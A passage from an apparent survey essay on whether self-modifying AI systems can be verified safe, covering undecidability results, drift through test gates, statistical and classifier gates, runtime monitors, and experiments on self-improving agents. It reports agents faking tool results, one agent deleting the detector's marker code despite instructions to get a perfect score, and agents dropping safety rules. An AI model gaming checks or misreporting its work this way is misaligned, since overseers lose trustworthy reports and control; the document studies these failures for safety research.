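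Checking a program only up to a time limit can also take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about a program's first *T* steps must, for some programs, do about as much work as running them for *T* steps. In the worst case, then, a perfect inspection can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action, which gives engineers a reason to build the sandbox.

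### Whether finite machines escape the theorems

Turing's and Rice's theorems assume that programs can use unlimited time and memory. On real computers, both are limited, and Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always halt. In a June 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues that neither limited resources nor guaranteed halting removes the problem.

Part of his argument is that checking may take too much computation. In principle, a computer can check one fixed, finite system by going through every possibility, but there may be far too many. His example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Pérez-Acle has a similar result for memory. A checker that is always right about programs with *m* bits of memory needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them. For programs that fill the coding agent's folder, that is about one step for each possible state of the folder.

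Gumbau Mezquita's other argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every object has this property" and "some object is related to that one". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with definite relations among them, such as ten computers and the cables that connect them.

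This proof also relies on the halting problem. For any machine *M*, a logician can write a statement describing a complete record of *M*'s run from start to halt. Some finite structure satisfies the statement exactly when *M* halts, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when *M* never halts. An algorithm that listed every statement true in all finite structures would eventually identify every machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

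Gumbau Mezquita infers that engineers can certify a safety property for one finite configuration of hardware, but that no algorithm can certify it across all of them. The inference holds for a method that must handle every safety property that someone could write in the language. It does not hold for each property taken separately. Consider this statement:

If every outgoing message passes through the filter, and no message that passes through the filter contains company code, then no outgoing message contains company code.

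This is true of every network, whatever its size, and the proof takes one line. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a machine that recognises all truths of this kind, but people can still prove many of them. The argument also does little to weaken Melo and colleagues' proposal, because they build only systems that come with a proof and don't try to check every finite system.

### Whether an algorithm can predict the next version

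Gumbau Mezquita's most relevant result is about change. He represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns every program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). Let *P* be the safety property. His theorem makes these assumptions:

- If two programs behave alike, their next versions also behave alike.
- The silent program, which runs forever without producing anything, lacks *P*, and so does its next version.
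- At least one program that has *P* loses it at the next step.

He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program *x*, whether *x* and Φ(*x*) match on *P*, meaning that both have it or both lack it. By the first assumption, whether they match depends only on how *x* behaves. The silent program matches its next version and the program that loses *P* does not, so this property holds for some programs but not others, and Rice's theorem applies.

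He then concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even when we know that the present one is. His own example is a counterexample. There, *P* means giving an answer for every input, and Φ removes every answer except the one for input 0, so any program that has *P* loses it. An algorithm that always predicts the loss will therefore be right about every program known to have *P*. However, no algorithm can decide whether the present program has *P*.

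The conclusion can still be proved for prohibitions such as "never leak the company's code", which the silent program obeys. Suppose its next version obeys the prohibition too, and *q* is a safe program whose next version leaks. We can then write a program that silently runs *A* on *i* and then behaves like *q*. This program is safe whether or not *A* finishes, but its next version leaks exactly when *A* finishes. An algorithm that could always predict whether the next version is safe would again solve the halting problem. So the warning is sound for properties like the coding agent's, provided the rule for change can turn some safe programs into unsafe ones.

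Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have reached "semantic stasis", meaning their behaviour no longer changes. On this view, only narrow AI can be certified safe forever, because a general AI keeps changing.

The coding agent behind its filter is a counterexample to the broad claim. It can keep writing new tools, so its behaviour may never settle, yet the proof by invariant covers all its versions. The theorem does not apply to this design, because no permitted change turns a safe version into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that designers can avoid the theorem by allowing only a small, fixed set of changes, though this limits self-improvement somewhat. The coding agent is not restricted in this way, since its folder can hold any script that fits and the filter limits only what leaves the machine.

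The claim also fails when all his assumptions hold. Suppose that messages are whole numbers and 13 represents the company's code. A program has *P* if it always answers and never answers 13. The rule for change adds 1 to every answer. Programs that behave alike still behave alike after the change, and the silent program stays silent. But a program that always answers 12 answers 13 after the change, so it loses *P*.

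If the first program always answers 14, its later versions answer 15, 16, 17 and so on, so its behaviour never stops changing. Every version has *P*, because adding 1 to a number above 13 cannot give 13. Gumbau Mezquita argues that certifying such a sequence would decide the question for all programs, but the sequence includes only a few of them.

He has a stronger case against relying on tests. If a checker tests a system on a finite set of inputs at each stage, and passes any system that gets them all right, some changing system will pass every time while misbehaving on other inputs. The argument is correct, but it applies only to checkers that judge a system by samples of its behaviour. He says any checker that finishes must work this way, but a proof-checker does not, because a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the proof about adding 1 does.

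Gumbau Mezquita also gives a formal version of Yampolskiy's chain of checkers. He argues that an AI supervisor would have to be as general as the AI it supervises, so its own reliability over time would be equally undecidable, and adding another supervisor would only move the problem up a level. This is a serious objection to a supervisor that must understand everything the agent does and may also modify itself, but the filter does neither.

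### From all programs to a particular program

Much of the dispute comes down to the difference between two statements:

- There is no algorithm that can decide correctly, for every program, whether it is safe.
- For every program that keeps changing, there is no proof that it will stay safe.

The theorems establish the first statement. The second would need a separate argument for each program, and the program that starts at 14 refutes it. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes the same point about the halting problem, which does not rule out an algorithm that gives answers for some inputs. For example, a program that counts to ten and stops clearly halts.

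People who think verification is impossible could reply that these are toy examples, and that a highly general AI would be nothing like them. They seem right that such an AI would be much harder to verify. Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large language model will do, and engineers can't state precisely what they would want to prove. But these difficulties come from the model's size and obscurity and from the lack of a definition of safety. Researchers could make progress on both problems without contradicting Rice's theorem.

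Greater freedom to change also does not always make a system's safety harder to judge. If the coding agent had no filter and was allowed to install any software, it would clearly not count as a safe design. The hard cases are systems that are allowed to make dangerous changes but might be relied on never to make them. Their safety in practice depends on the model's judgement, which nobody can yet analyse.

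For the claims "this version is safe" and "this design is safe", the theorems rule out a single automatic method that always gives the right answer. Engineers can still prove either claim about a particular system if they build it with the proof in mind. For the claim "every design in the class is safe", the theorems rule out an automatic test that admits all the safe programs and no others. They still allow a class that leaves out some safe designs, as the class of agents behind filters does.

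The theorems do not support the claim that every design in the class is unsafe. Rice's theorem applies to a property only if some programs have it and others lack it. If every program in a class were unsafe, a checker that always answered "unsafe" would be right about all of them, so safety would be decidable for that class. If safety is undecidable for a class of self-modifying systems, then some of its members must be safe.

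## Whether a verdict on one design survives the design's own changes

The limits on general checkers still allow verdicts on particular designs, but calling a self-modifying design safe is a claim about every version it could turn itself into. If the set of versions is open-ended, judging one design means judging a family of designs.

The family of later versions that one design can produce can be as varied as the classes that design-by-design assessors refuse to judge. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has no network filter. After a year, one copy might have twenty scripts for searching text, while another has a tool that publishes software to outside servers. On their first day, two agents from different companies could easily resemble each other more than either resembles its own later versions.

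A proof by invariant avoids the problem by relying on a property that every version of the design shares. Without such a proof, assessors have to watch how the design changes and assume that future runs will be similar, which gives much weaker support for a verdict. Even if 14% of runs would end in a violation, 20 independent runs would all finish without one about one time in twenty. The evidence also covers only runs of about the same length as those observed, in similar surroundings.

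### How every change can pass while the work gets worse

Testing each new version against the last seems to solve this, but Moser and colleagues prove that a series of successful tests can hide a steady loss. In their Proposition 2, a program's true score is the number of tasks it eventually solves, and its measured score is the number it solves within a time limit. A gate accepts a new version whenever the measured score rises. With six tasks, the versions could be:

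| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | Fast | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Fails | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fails | Fails | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fails | Fails | Fails | 3 | 3 |

"Slow" means the program solves the task just after the limit. Each change speeds up one task and breaks another, so the measured score rises and the change passes the gate. With 2*k* tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to *k* over *k* changes while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. The gate computes the measured score correctly, and none of the programs is built to fool it. This is an example of *drift*, the gradual loss of a wanted property over many changes that each passed a check.

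A longer time limit reveals the loss, because slow successes then count and the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3. But the assessor also has to rerun an old version under the longer limit. Version 3 scores 3 under either limit, which looks like progress compared with the 0 recorded for version 0 under the shorter limit. Rerunning version 0 under the longer limit gives a score of 6, which shows the decline.

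In this example, a longer test after every second change would catch the problem before the program lost more than two tasks. Real losses might come faster or show up only under an even longer limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow when whatever proposes the changes adapts to the schedule of longer tests. Their result shows only that such a series of changes is possible, and experiments are needed to find out how often real agents follow one.

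### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test results where the original Gödel machine required proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent could rewrite its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow. It could not change its language model's weights or the outer program that ran the search.

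In each round, the outer program picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, another benchmark, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a way to make several attempts and choose the best. Performance dropped twice along the line of agents leading to the best SWE-bench agent, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line.

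Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox and found no sign of harmful behaviour in these experiments. In a separate experiment, however, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result without using the tool, for example reporting that all tests had passed when none had run. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code record special markers whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

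The search ran for 150 rounds and rewarded agents for avoiding these false reports. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after two changes. The second change removed the code that recorded the markers, although the agent's instructions said not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found none.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. But the detector still depended on markers produced by code that the agents could edit. An assessor who compared the perfect score with earlier ones would have concluded that the problem was solved, even though the change had disabled the test.

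Later systems use better search methods or change more of themselves. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. Measuring safety in a similar way would mean judging an agent partly by its descendants, which is closer to what we need for a verdict on a design.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent (2026)* credits the editable improvement procedure in Hyperagents with better performance across several domains. However, making that procedure editable leaves fewer fixed parts for a safety case to rely on. The experiments in *Hyperagents (2026)* ran in containers without general access to outside networks, and the agents could not see the final test tasks. The paper accepts that these precautions may become harder to maintain as systems grow more capable, and that agents could still game the scores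 used during the search. The results are good evidence that agents can improve while changing more of themselves, but they are of little help in judging whether a safety verdict would still hold after those changes.

### Four routes of change

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety directly for changes to a model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

| Route | What happened | Safety measure | Before | After |
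|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Four models trained on coding tasks they had set themselves | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0–70.5% | 57.0–63.5% |
| Model | Two of these models, both specialised in code | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% and 32.5% | 0.6% and 5.0% |
| Model | A computer-use agent trained on tasks chosen from its failures | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
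| Memory | A coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of work | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents built on eight models made tools and reused them | Unsafe handling of the later task | Not measured | 65.5% on average |
| Workflow | A program optimised how an agent wrote code over 20 rounds | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The memory result matters most for the bug-fixing agent, because the weights never changed. The saved strategies came from ordinary software problems, yet attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time with them and 0.6% without. The tool figure has no baseline, so it shows that agents often make insecure tools but not that they got worse. In a related test, Shao and colleagues offered agents public software in which they had hidden malicious code. Even the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of it.

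The optimised workflow made three attempts at each answer and then selected one, tending to select fuller answers. When asked for malicious software, it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message. An assessor reading the workflow could easily have missed this risk.

Safety also declined at different speeds. When Shao and colleagues tested models every 10 steps during 200 steps of self-training, safety fell gradually. A customer-service agent that learned from memory stayed stable until about round 60 of 100, when its safety collapsed. It had just received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Tests up to round 50 would have found no trend. This run used only ten test questions, so the exact timing means little, but it shows that one experience can matter more than dozens of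 earlier ones.

*SEABench (2026)* objects that comparing safety before and after self-modification does not show that the modification caused the failures. This seems a fair criticism of the memory experiment, where adding any long text to the prompt might have weakened refusals. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in safety after self-training, since safety fell in all 14 comparisons across the four models and four tests. But further training on ordinary material can also weaken a model's safety, so the model's choice of its own tasks may not have caused the harm.

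In a longer run, the losses were much smaller. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents (2026)* followed an agent through more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. The success rate of attacks rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. That increase is small for an agent that was already failing about half the tests.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems (2026)* warns that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation would lead to a 40% loss after 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6. This calculation assumes a steady loss that nobody repairs. At 1% per step, the web agent would have had almost no compliance left after 800 steps. The actual rate has to be measured, and measurements so far differ widely.

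Repairs restored only part of the lost safety. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64%. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below its original 99.4%.

### Retesting small changes

Defenders of design-by-design assessment can reply that most changes are small. A company can rerun its tests whenever the agent saves a script or rewords an instruction, and restore an earlier version if the new one fails. The best evidence for this comes from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which language models repeatedly edited small programs that decide whether an action is permitted. All of the programs were correct at the start, and most of the edits aimed to make them more efficient.

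The main study followed 288 matched sets of runs for 12 generations. One procedure tested every candidate fully, and another could return to any earlier version that passed the current tests. Both ended with every program fully correct and needing, on average, over 43% fewer resources to run, not counting testing. Self-modifying programs can therefore remain safe through many rounds of useful changes, at least when researchers can define the correct behaviour exactly.

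But a passed test can go out of date even if the program stays the same. One money-saving edit stored the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when a local version number changed. This worked until the researchers introduced delegated permission, which someone else could withdraw without changing that number. After changes like this, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, acted without permission. The original programs, which checked every time, stayed correct.

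The outcome depended on how the system used its test results. In 22 of 48 runs built partly from components of the Darwin Gödel Machine, selecting programs by their old scores kept an unsafe program in use, although the archive contained a correct one every time. Rescoring the archive under the new rules removed all 22 failures on the original tests, but tests with new combinations of events still found three unsafe programs among runs that continued for the same number of edits.

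Finding a failure also does not stop the failing program from running. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. Keeping the current program when no proposal passed left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, whereas returning to the original always restored safety. In a comparison that started from the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after the model edited the failed version for six rounds, compared with one when it went back to editing the original.

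Retesting has more trouble detecting the loss of a backup. Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, studied an assistant whose notes contained login details for several people. Four overlapping instructions told it not to use anyone else's. When the assistant ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of these instructions were each enough to prevent this, so the system could delete one of the two and still behave well.

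Deletions that left the assistant protected caused new harm in 1.6% of risky tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it unprotected. A test with four risky tasks would have about a 6% chance (1 − 0.984⁴) of revealing a harm that occurs 1.6% of the time. A company would probably accept a deletion that left the assistant protected, and it would be right that the new version was safe at the time.

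The loss matters when something else changes, such as the model the assistant runs on. After three accepted deletions, one version of the assistant caused harm in 2.5% of risky tasks with the original model. With a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, it misused login details in 57.5% of them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, by contrast, the coding improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent solved 59.5% of problems, while the first agent solved 19%. A company that switches models could therefore see the performance improvement it expected but lose a protection that its tests had never measured.

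Larger tests can even speed up this erosion. In another experiment by So and colleagues, a gate accepted a deletion only if it raised task success by a statistically significant amount. When one safeguard lowered success by 15 percentage points, all six runs with 20-task tests stayed protected, while all six with 40-task tests lost protection. The gate measured only task success, and the larger tests correctly detected that deleting the safeguard helped with ordinary tasks.

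Protecting the safety instructions from editing worked better. In four runs where a model could rewrite everything else, the assistant caused no harm when running on the original model and misused login details in 1.9% of tasks when running on the weaker one. But safety instructions can become less effective even when their wording doesn't change. GEPA, the prompt optimiser, kept every login rule word for word in three runs, yet two of the final versions misused login details with the weaker model, in 2 and 5 of 40 tasks. In both, GEPA had rewritten a note template so that it told the assistant to log in with the stored details. In most of their experiments, So and colleagues planted the deletions themselves. The results therefore show what tests can miss, but not how often real systems lose safeguards.

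The bug-fixing agent could have the same problem. Suppose its instructions forbid uploading company code and also require it to ask an engineer before any upload. The agent deletes the second rule to save time, and it still passes its tests because the model follows the first. If the company later switches to a cheaper model that often ignores the first rule, the agent could leak code without changing itself again. Retesting before the switch would probably catch this if the tests include tasks that tempt the agent to upload code. The network filter would block those uploads with either model.

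### What one system can tell us about another

If how a system changes itself determined what went wrong, assessors could learn about a new design from older ones that changed in the same way. Some evidence suggests it does. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, every self-trained model became less safe, and agents built on each of the eight models handled reused tools unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI (2026)* similarly groups risks by where a system keeps its changes and how it passes them on.

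Quintin Pope, writing about joint work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, tentatively expects changes to training data to be riskier than changes to training algorithms, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data. In his example, a model with a slight bias against some group removes "implausible" texts from the next model's training data. It might remove favourable texts about the group more often than hostile ones, so the next model would be more biased and filter more harshly. Small errors could plausibly grow this way. The workflow result shows that safety can also fall sharply when neither the data nor the training algorithm changes.

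The same route can also lead to quite different results. Three models had been editing the same kinds of program for the same purpose, but when Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced the new permission rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs mostly became unsafe, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tended to fail at permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. When the rules stayed the same, however, Qwen3 Coder's failed programs were the ones that most often remained in use after every proposed replacement had failed, so it was not simply the safest editor.

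The route therefore seems useful mainly for deciding what to test. An assessor who knows that the bug-fixing agent learns from saved notes should check whether those notes weaken its refusals, but cannot assume a drop of 45 percentage points just because another agent had one.

The rule for keeping changes may be a better guide. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared a rule that used old scores with one that used current tests. Both rules chose from the same archives, so the rule alone explains the difference in failures. Many designs could adopt the same rule, and they would form a narrower and more informative class than self-modifying AI in general. But the result comes from small programs with exact definitions of permission. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that might describe company code in plain English, because nobody has an equally reliable test for that.

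## Whether checking each change can replace judging designs

If assessors can learn more about safety from the rule for keeping changes than from the rest of a design, they could judge the rule and mostly ignore the rest. They would base the safety claim on a fixed part of the system, either a gate that checks every proposed change or a monitor that checks every action. The claim would then cover any agent subject to that check, including agents nobody has examined.

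### How small errors add up

Suppose a gate accepts only 0.1% of unsafe changes. If it receives 1,000 independent unsafe proposals, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 5,000 such proposals, the chance is over 99%.

An error budget prevents this by limiting the probability of ever making a mistake. Designers choose the limit, say 5%, and divide it among all the tests the gate will run. For example, test number *k* could get 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These shares never add up to more than 5%. The probability of at least one mistake can't exceed their sum, even if the tests are not independent, so the gate can run any number of tests without exceeding the limit.

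The drawback is that later changes need stronger evidence. Suppose the company that uses the bug-fixing agent accepts a new version only if tests show that it leaks code in fewer than one job in 1,000. Under this schedule, the first change needs about 3,700 test jobs in a row without a leak, and the thousandth needs about 16,800. The number of test jobs grows less than fivefold even though the allowed error shrinks by a factor of 500,000. An error budget is therefore practical if tests are easy to run, though 3,700 jobs is already a lot of testing for one new script.

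### A limit on gates that sort changes by appearance

Many gates measure some features of a proposed change and use a classifier to label it safe or unsafe, instead of running thousands of fresh tests. Scrivens (2026) argues in a March preprint, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, that such a gate cannot stay both safe and useful for long.

Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts change number *n* if the change is unsafe, and let TPRₙ (the true positive rate) be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

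- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, which leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change.
- The sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite, so the gate never stops accepting safe changes.

As with soundness and completeness, a gate can easily meet either condition alone. If safe and unsafe changes can look alike to the classifier, the two rates are linked by a standard inequality:

TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β

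The constant *C* depends on how much the two kinds of change overlap, and β is less than 1. In the example below, *C* can be 2.7 and β can be 2/3. Reducing the false acceptance rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million then lowers the highest possible true acceptance rate from 2.7% to 0.027%. Scrivens proves that if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as *c*/*n*^*p*, for some constant *c* and *p* above 1, the sum of the TPRₙ is finite, so the system would almost certainly stop improving eventually.

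The proof has an exception for risk that shrinks very slowly. If δₙ is 1/(*n*(ln *n*)²), the total risk is still finite, but the inequality no longer implies that the total of true acceptances is finite. Scrivens accepts that the best classifier might then meet both conditions. To cover such cases, he calculates the most that any classifier can achieve over a fixed number of changes.

In his main example, a system proposes a million changes and the δₙ may add up to at most 1. The classifier gives each change a score. Unsafe changes score 0 on average and safe ones score 1, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is called the separation, so here it is 1. The best result then follows in four steps:

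1. The gate does best by dividing the budget equally, because each extra bit of risk allowed on one change gains less than the bit before. Every δₙ is therefore one in a million.
2. An unsafe change scores above 4.753 one time in a million, so the gate accepts only scores above 4.753.
3. A safe change must score 3.753 above its own average to pass, which has a probability of about 0.0000872.
4. Over a million changes, this gives 1,000,000 × 0.0000872, or about 87 acceptances.

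In symbols, the maximum for *N* changes, a budget *B* and a separation Δ is *N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Even if all one million changes were safe, the gate would accept only about 87. A budget of 1 also allows a lot of risk, because if all the changes were unsafe, the gate would pass at least one with a probability of about 63%, like the gate in the first example. With a budget of 0.05, it could accept only about 8 safe changes.

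Scrivens compares the 87 with 500,000 for a gate that proves changes safe, a figure that assumes it accepts half of them. But the classifier's result depends heavily on the separation:

| Separation | Most safe changes accepted out of a million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 600,000 |

A classifier with a separation of 5 would therefore beat the assumed verifier. Whether engineers can build one depends on why safe and unsafe changes look alike. If a harmful script has the same measured features as a harmless one, scoring it again gives no new information, but running it on new tasks might.

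The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), found very little separation, between 0.059 and 0.091, in three simulated robots. In another simulation, a small neural network steered a robot around obstacles while Scrivens made random changes to the network's 240 weights. One classifier accepted 42% of the safe changes and 37% of the unsafe ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Another, which Scrivens retrained during the run, rejected every change after step 42. None of the 18 classifiers met both conditions, but many of them kept a roughly constant error rate, which breaks the first condition on a long enough run no matter how good the classifier is.

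The theorems also assume changes are continuous, like small adjustments to weights, and the main ones assume the mix of proposals stays the same. Scrivens says they may not apply to discrete changes. The coding agent's scripts are text, so changes to them are discrete, and his numbers give reason to worry about its reviewer but don't prove that it must fail.

### What the proposed verifier checks

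In Scrivens's alternative, engineers start with weights they have verified as safe and measure the margin *m* by which the system stays out of danger. They then find a number *L* such that changing the weights by a distance *x* changes the behaviour by at most *L* × *x*. Any weights within *m*/*L* of the starting point must also be safe, so the gate only has to measure the distance, which takes a fraction of a millisecond.

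In the simulation, the robot stayed at least 0.326 units from every obstacle, and Scrivens estimated *L* at about 44.6, so the safe distance was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes without error. But these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones he had used to test the classifiers. Almost all changes of that larger size would have fallen outside the safe distance.

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. He trained 147,456 added weights, about 0.1% of the model's size, on ordinary text. He counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below twice its value after training. All 50 random changes within the chosen distance passed. So did 92 of 100 changes beyond it, so the gate would have rejected many safe versions. He estimated that it would accept about 35% of them.

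This definition of safety is very narrow. A model that writes fluent malware can have excellent perplexity, so the test only shows that small changes did not ruin the model's English. The value of *L* was also estimated, from 100 random directions in 147,456 dimensions, with a safety factor of five. A training process that searches for ways to change behaviour might find a steeper direction. Scrivens has proved values of *L* only for networks with up to 17,408 weights.

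A system can change by more than the safe distance only if the verifier chooses a new starting point near the limit of that distance and verifies it from scratch. In a test on a model with 7.6 billion weights, Scrivens's method did this 42 times in 200 training steps and detected no violations. But when he replaced the simple safety check with a stricter one based on 50 prompts, the stricter check found 20 violations that the simple one had missed. The distance rule saves work between starting points, but someone still has to judge the version at each new one, using a test that can detect the relevant harm.

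### A gate that uses statistics instead of proofs

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a check on each change that works within an error budget. It requires fresh test results showing that the change is an improvement, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof.

When the system proposes a change, the gate freezes the current and new versions and reserves a share of the budget before it sees any results. It then runs both versions on the same new tasks and keeps a running score that starts at 1. In the simplest form, the gate multiplies the score by 1.2 whenever the new version does better and by 0.8 whenever it does worse. If the new version is no better on average, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. If the gate reserved 2.5% for the change, it can therefore accept the change as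 soon as the score reaches 40, and stopping early doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a program that estimates areas under curves and can change how finely it divides them. In 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, a gate that used only eight results per proposal accepted at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5% of runs. The statistical gate did so in none, and its final programs solved slightly more tasks (77.7% against 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many test results. A simpler gate, which allowed a 5% chance of error on each test and set no limit on the overall chance of error, also accepted no such changes and needed slightly fewer results than the statistical gate.

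In simulations with weaker improvements, the budget did reduce the share of runs containing a mistake, from almost 4% with the simpler gate to under 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that had no effect, though, and it also led the gate to accept fewer real improvements. When even the best changes were small, the gate with the budget accepted 0.3 real improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for the simpler gate.

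Wu and colleagues also ran the gate twice while training an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on the confirmation images, and the gate accepted it. The second looked 0.4 points better during development but gained nothing on the confirmation images, so the gate rejected it. Two decisions are too few to show how often the gate would be wrong over a long run. The revised paper no longer counts several learning results from the original 2025 version as certified, because the statistical bounds in the graphs of those results did not support the decision to accept.

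An independent comparison by Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found the gate extremely strict. Agents edited their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds, with five runs for each combination of three benchmarks and two language models. The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of mistakes among accepted changes, rather than the chance of accepting any mistakes at all. PACE, an earlier method, limits the chance of error on each change separately.

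| Gate | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Average gain in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel machine, version 1 | None accepted | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel machine, version 2 | 0% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |

The second version of the statistical Gödel machine accepted just three changes in all 30 runs, partly because its 200 validation examples were too few to satisfy a strict test. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in theory, that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable self-improvement can go.

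The careless gate did almost as well as TRUST on final scores because later improvements made up for its bad changes. Limiting the share of mistakes therefore suits quality better than safety. If one new tool in a hundred leaks the company's code, the share of mistakes is only 1%, but later improvements cannot undo the leak. TRUST also does not count a loss as a mistake if it is smaller than a chosen tolerance (10 percentage points in these tests), so a series of tolerated losses could add up to drift.

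All these gates certify a higher score on some set of tasks, so engineers would need a score that measures safety to certify it. The guarantee also applies only to tasks like those in the test, and an agent that changes itself may start doing different tasks.

### Watching actions instead of changes

A monitor on actions can wait until a new version tries to do something, whereas a gate on changes has to predict what the version will do. A script could consult the company's reviewer and then do the opposite of what the verdict calls for, but that wouldn't help it get past a monitor, because the monitor responds to the upload instead of predicting it.

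Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such monitors can achieve. He considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. They know nothing about the program except what it has done so far. He showed that they can enforce a rule only if it meets three requirements:

- Each run either keeps or breaks the rule on its own, whatever the program might have done in other runs.
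- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing it does later can repair the violation.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists often reserve the term "safety property" for rules of this kind. One of Schneider's examples is that a program must never send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

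The company could apply this rule to its coding agent by counting only files that contain the company's code and messages to outside addresses. As with the network filter, the rule would hold for every script the agent might write and for any other agent behind the same monitor. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the monitor doesn't have to decide in advance whether a program will break the rule.

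The requirements exclude some important goals. A monitor can't exactly enforce a rule that outsiders learn nothing about a secret, because whether they learn anything depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. It can enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, such as a ban on all messages, but that also blocks harmless ones. It also can't enforce a rule that the agent must eventually fix every bug, because no finite record can show that the agent never will.

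Schneider points out that meeting all three requirements isn't always enough, because the monitor must be able to prevent a violation as well as detect it. If the rule is "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the database", a monitor can detect a violation in finite time, but it can't prevent one by stopping the program, since the clock keeps running.

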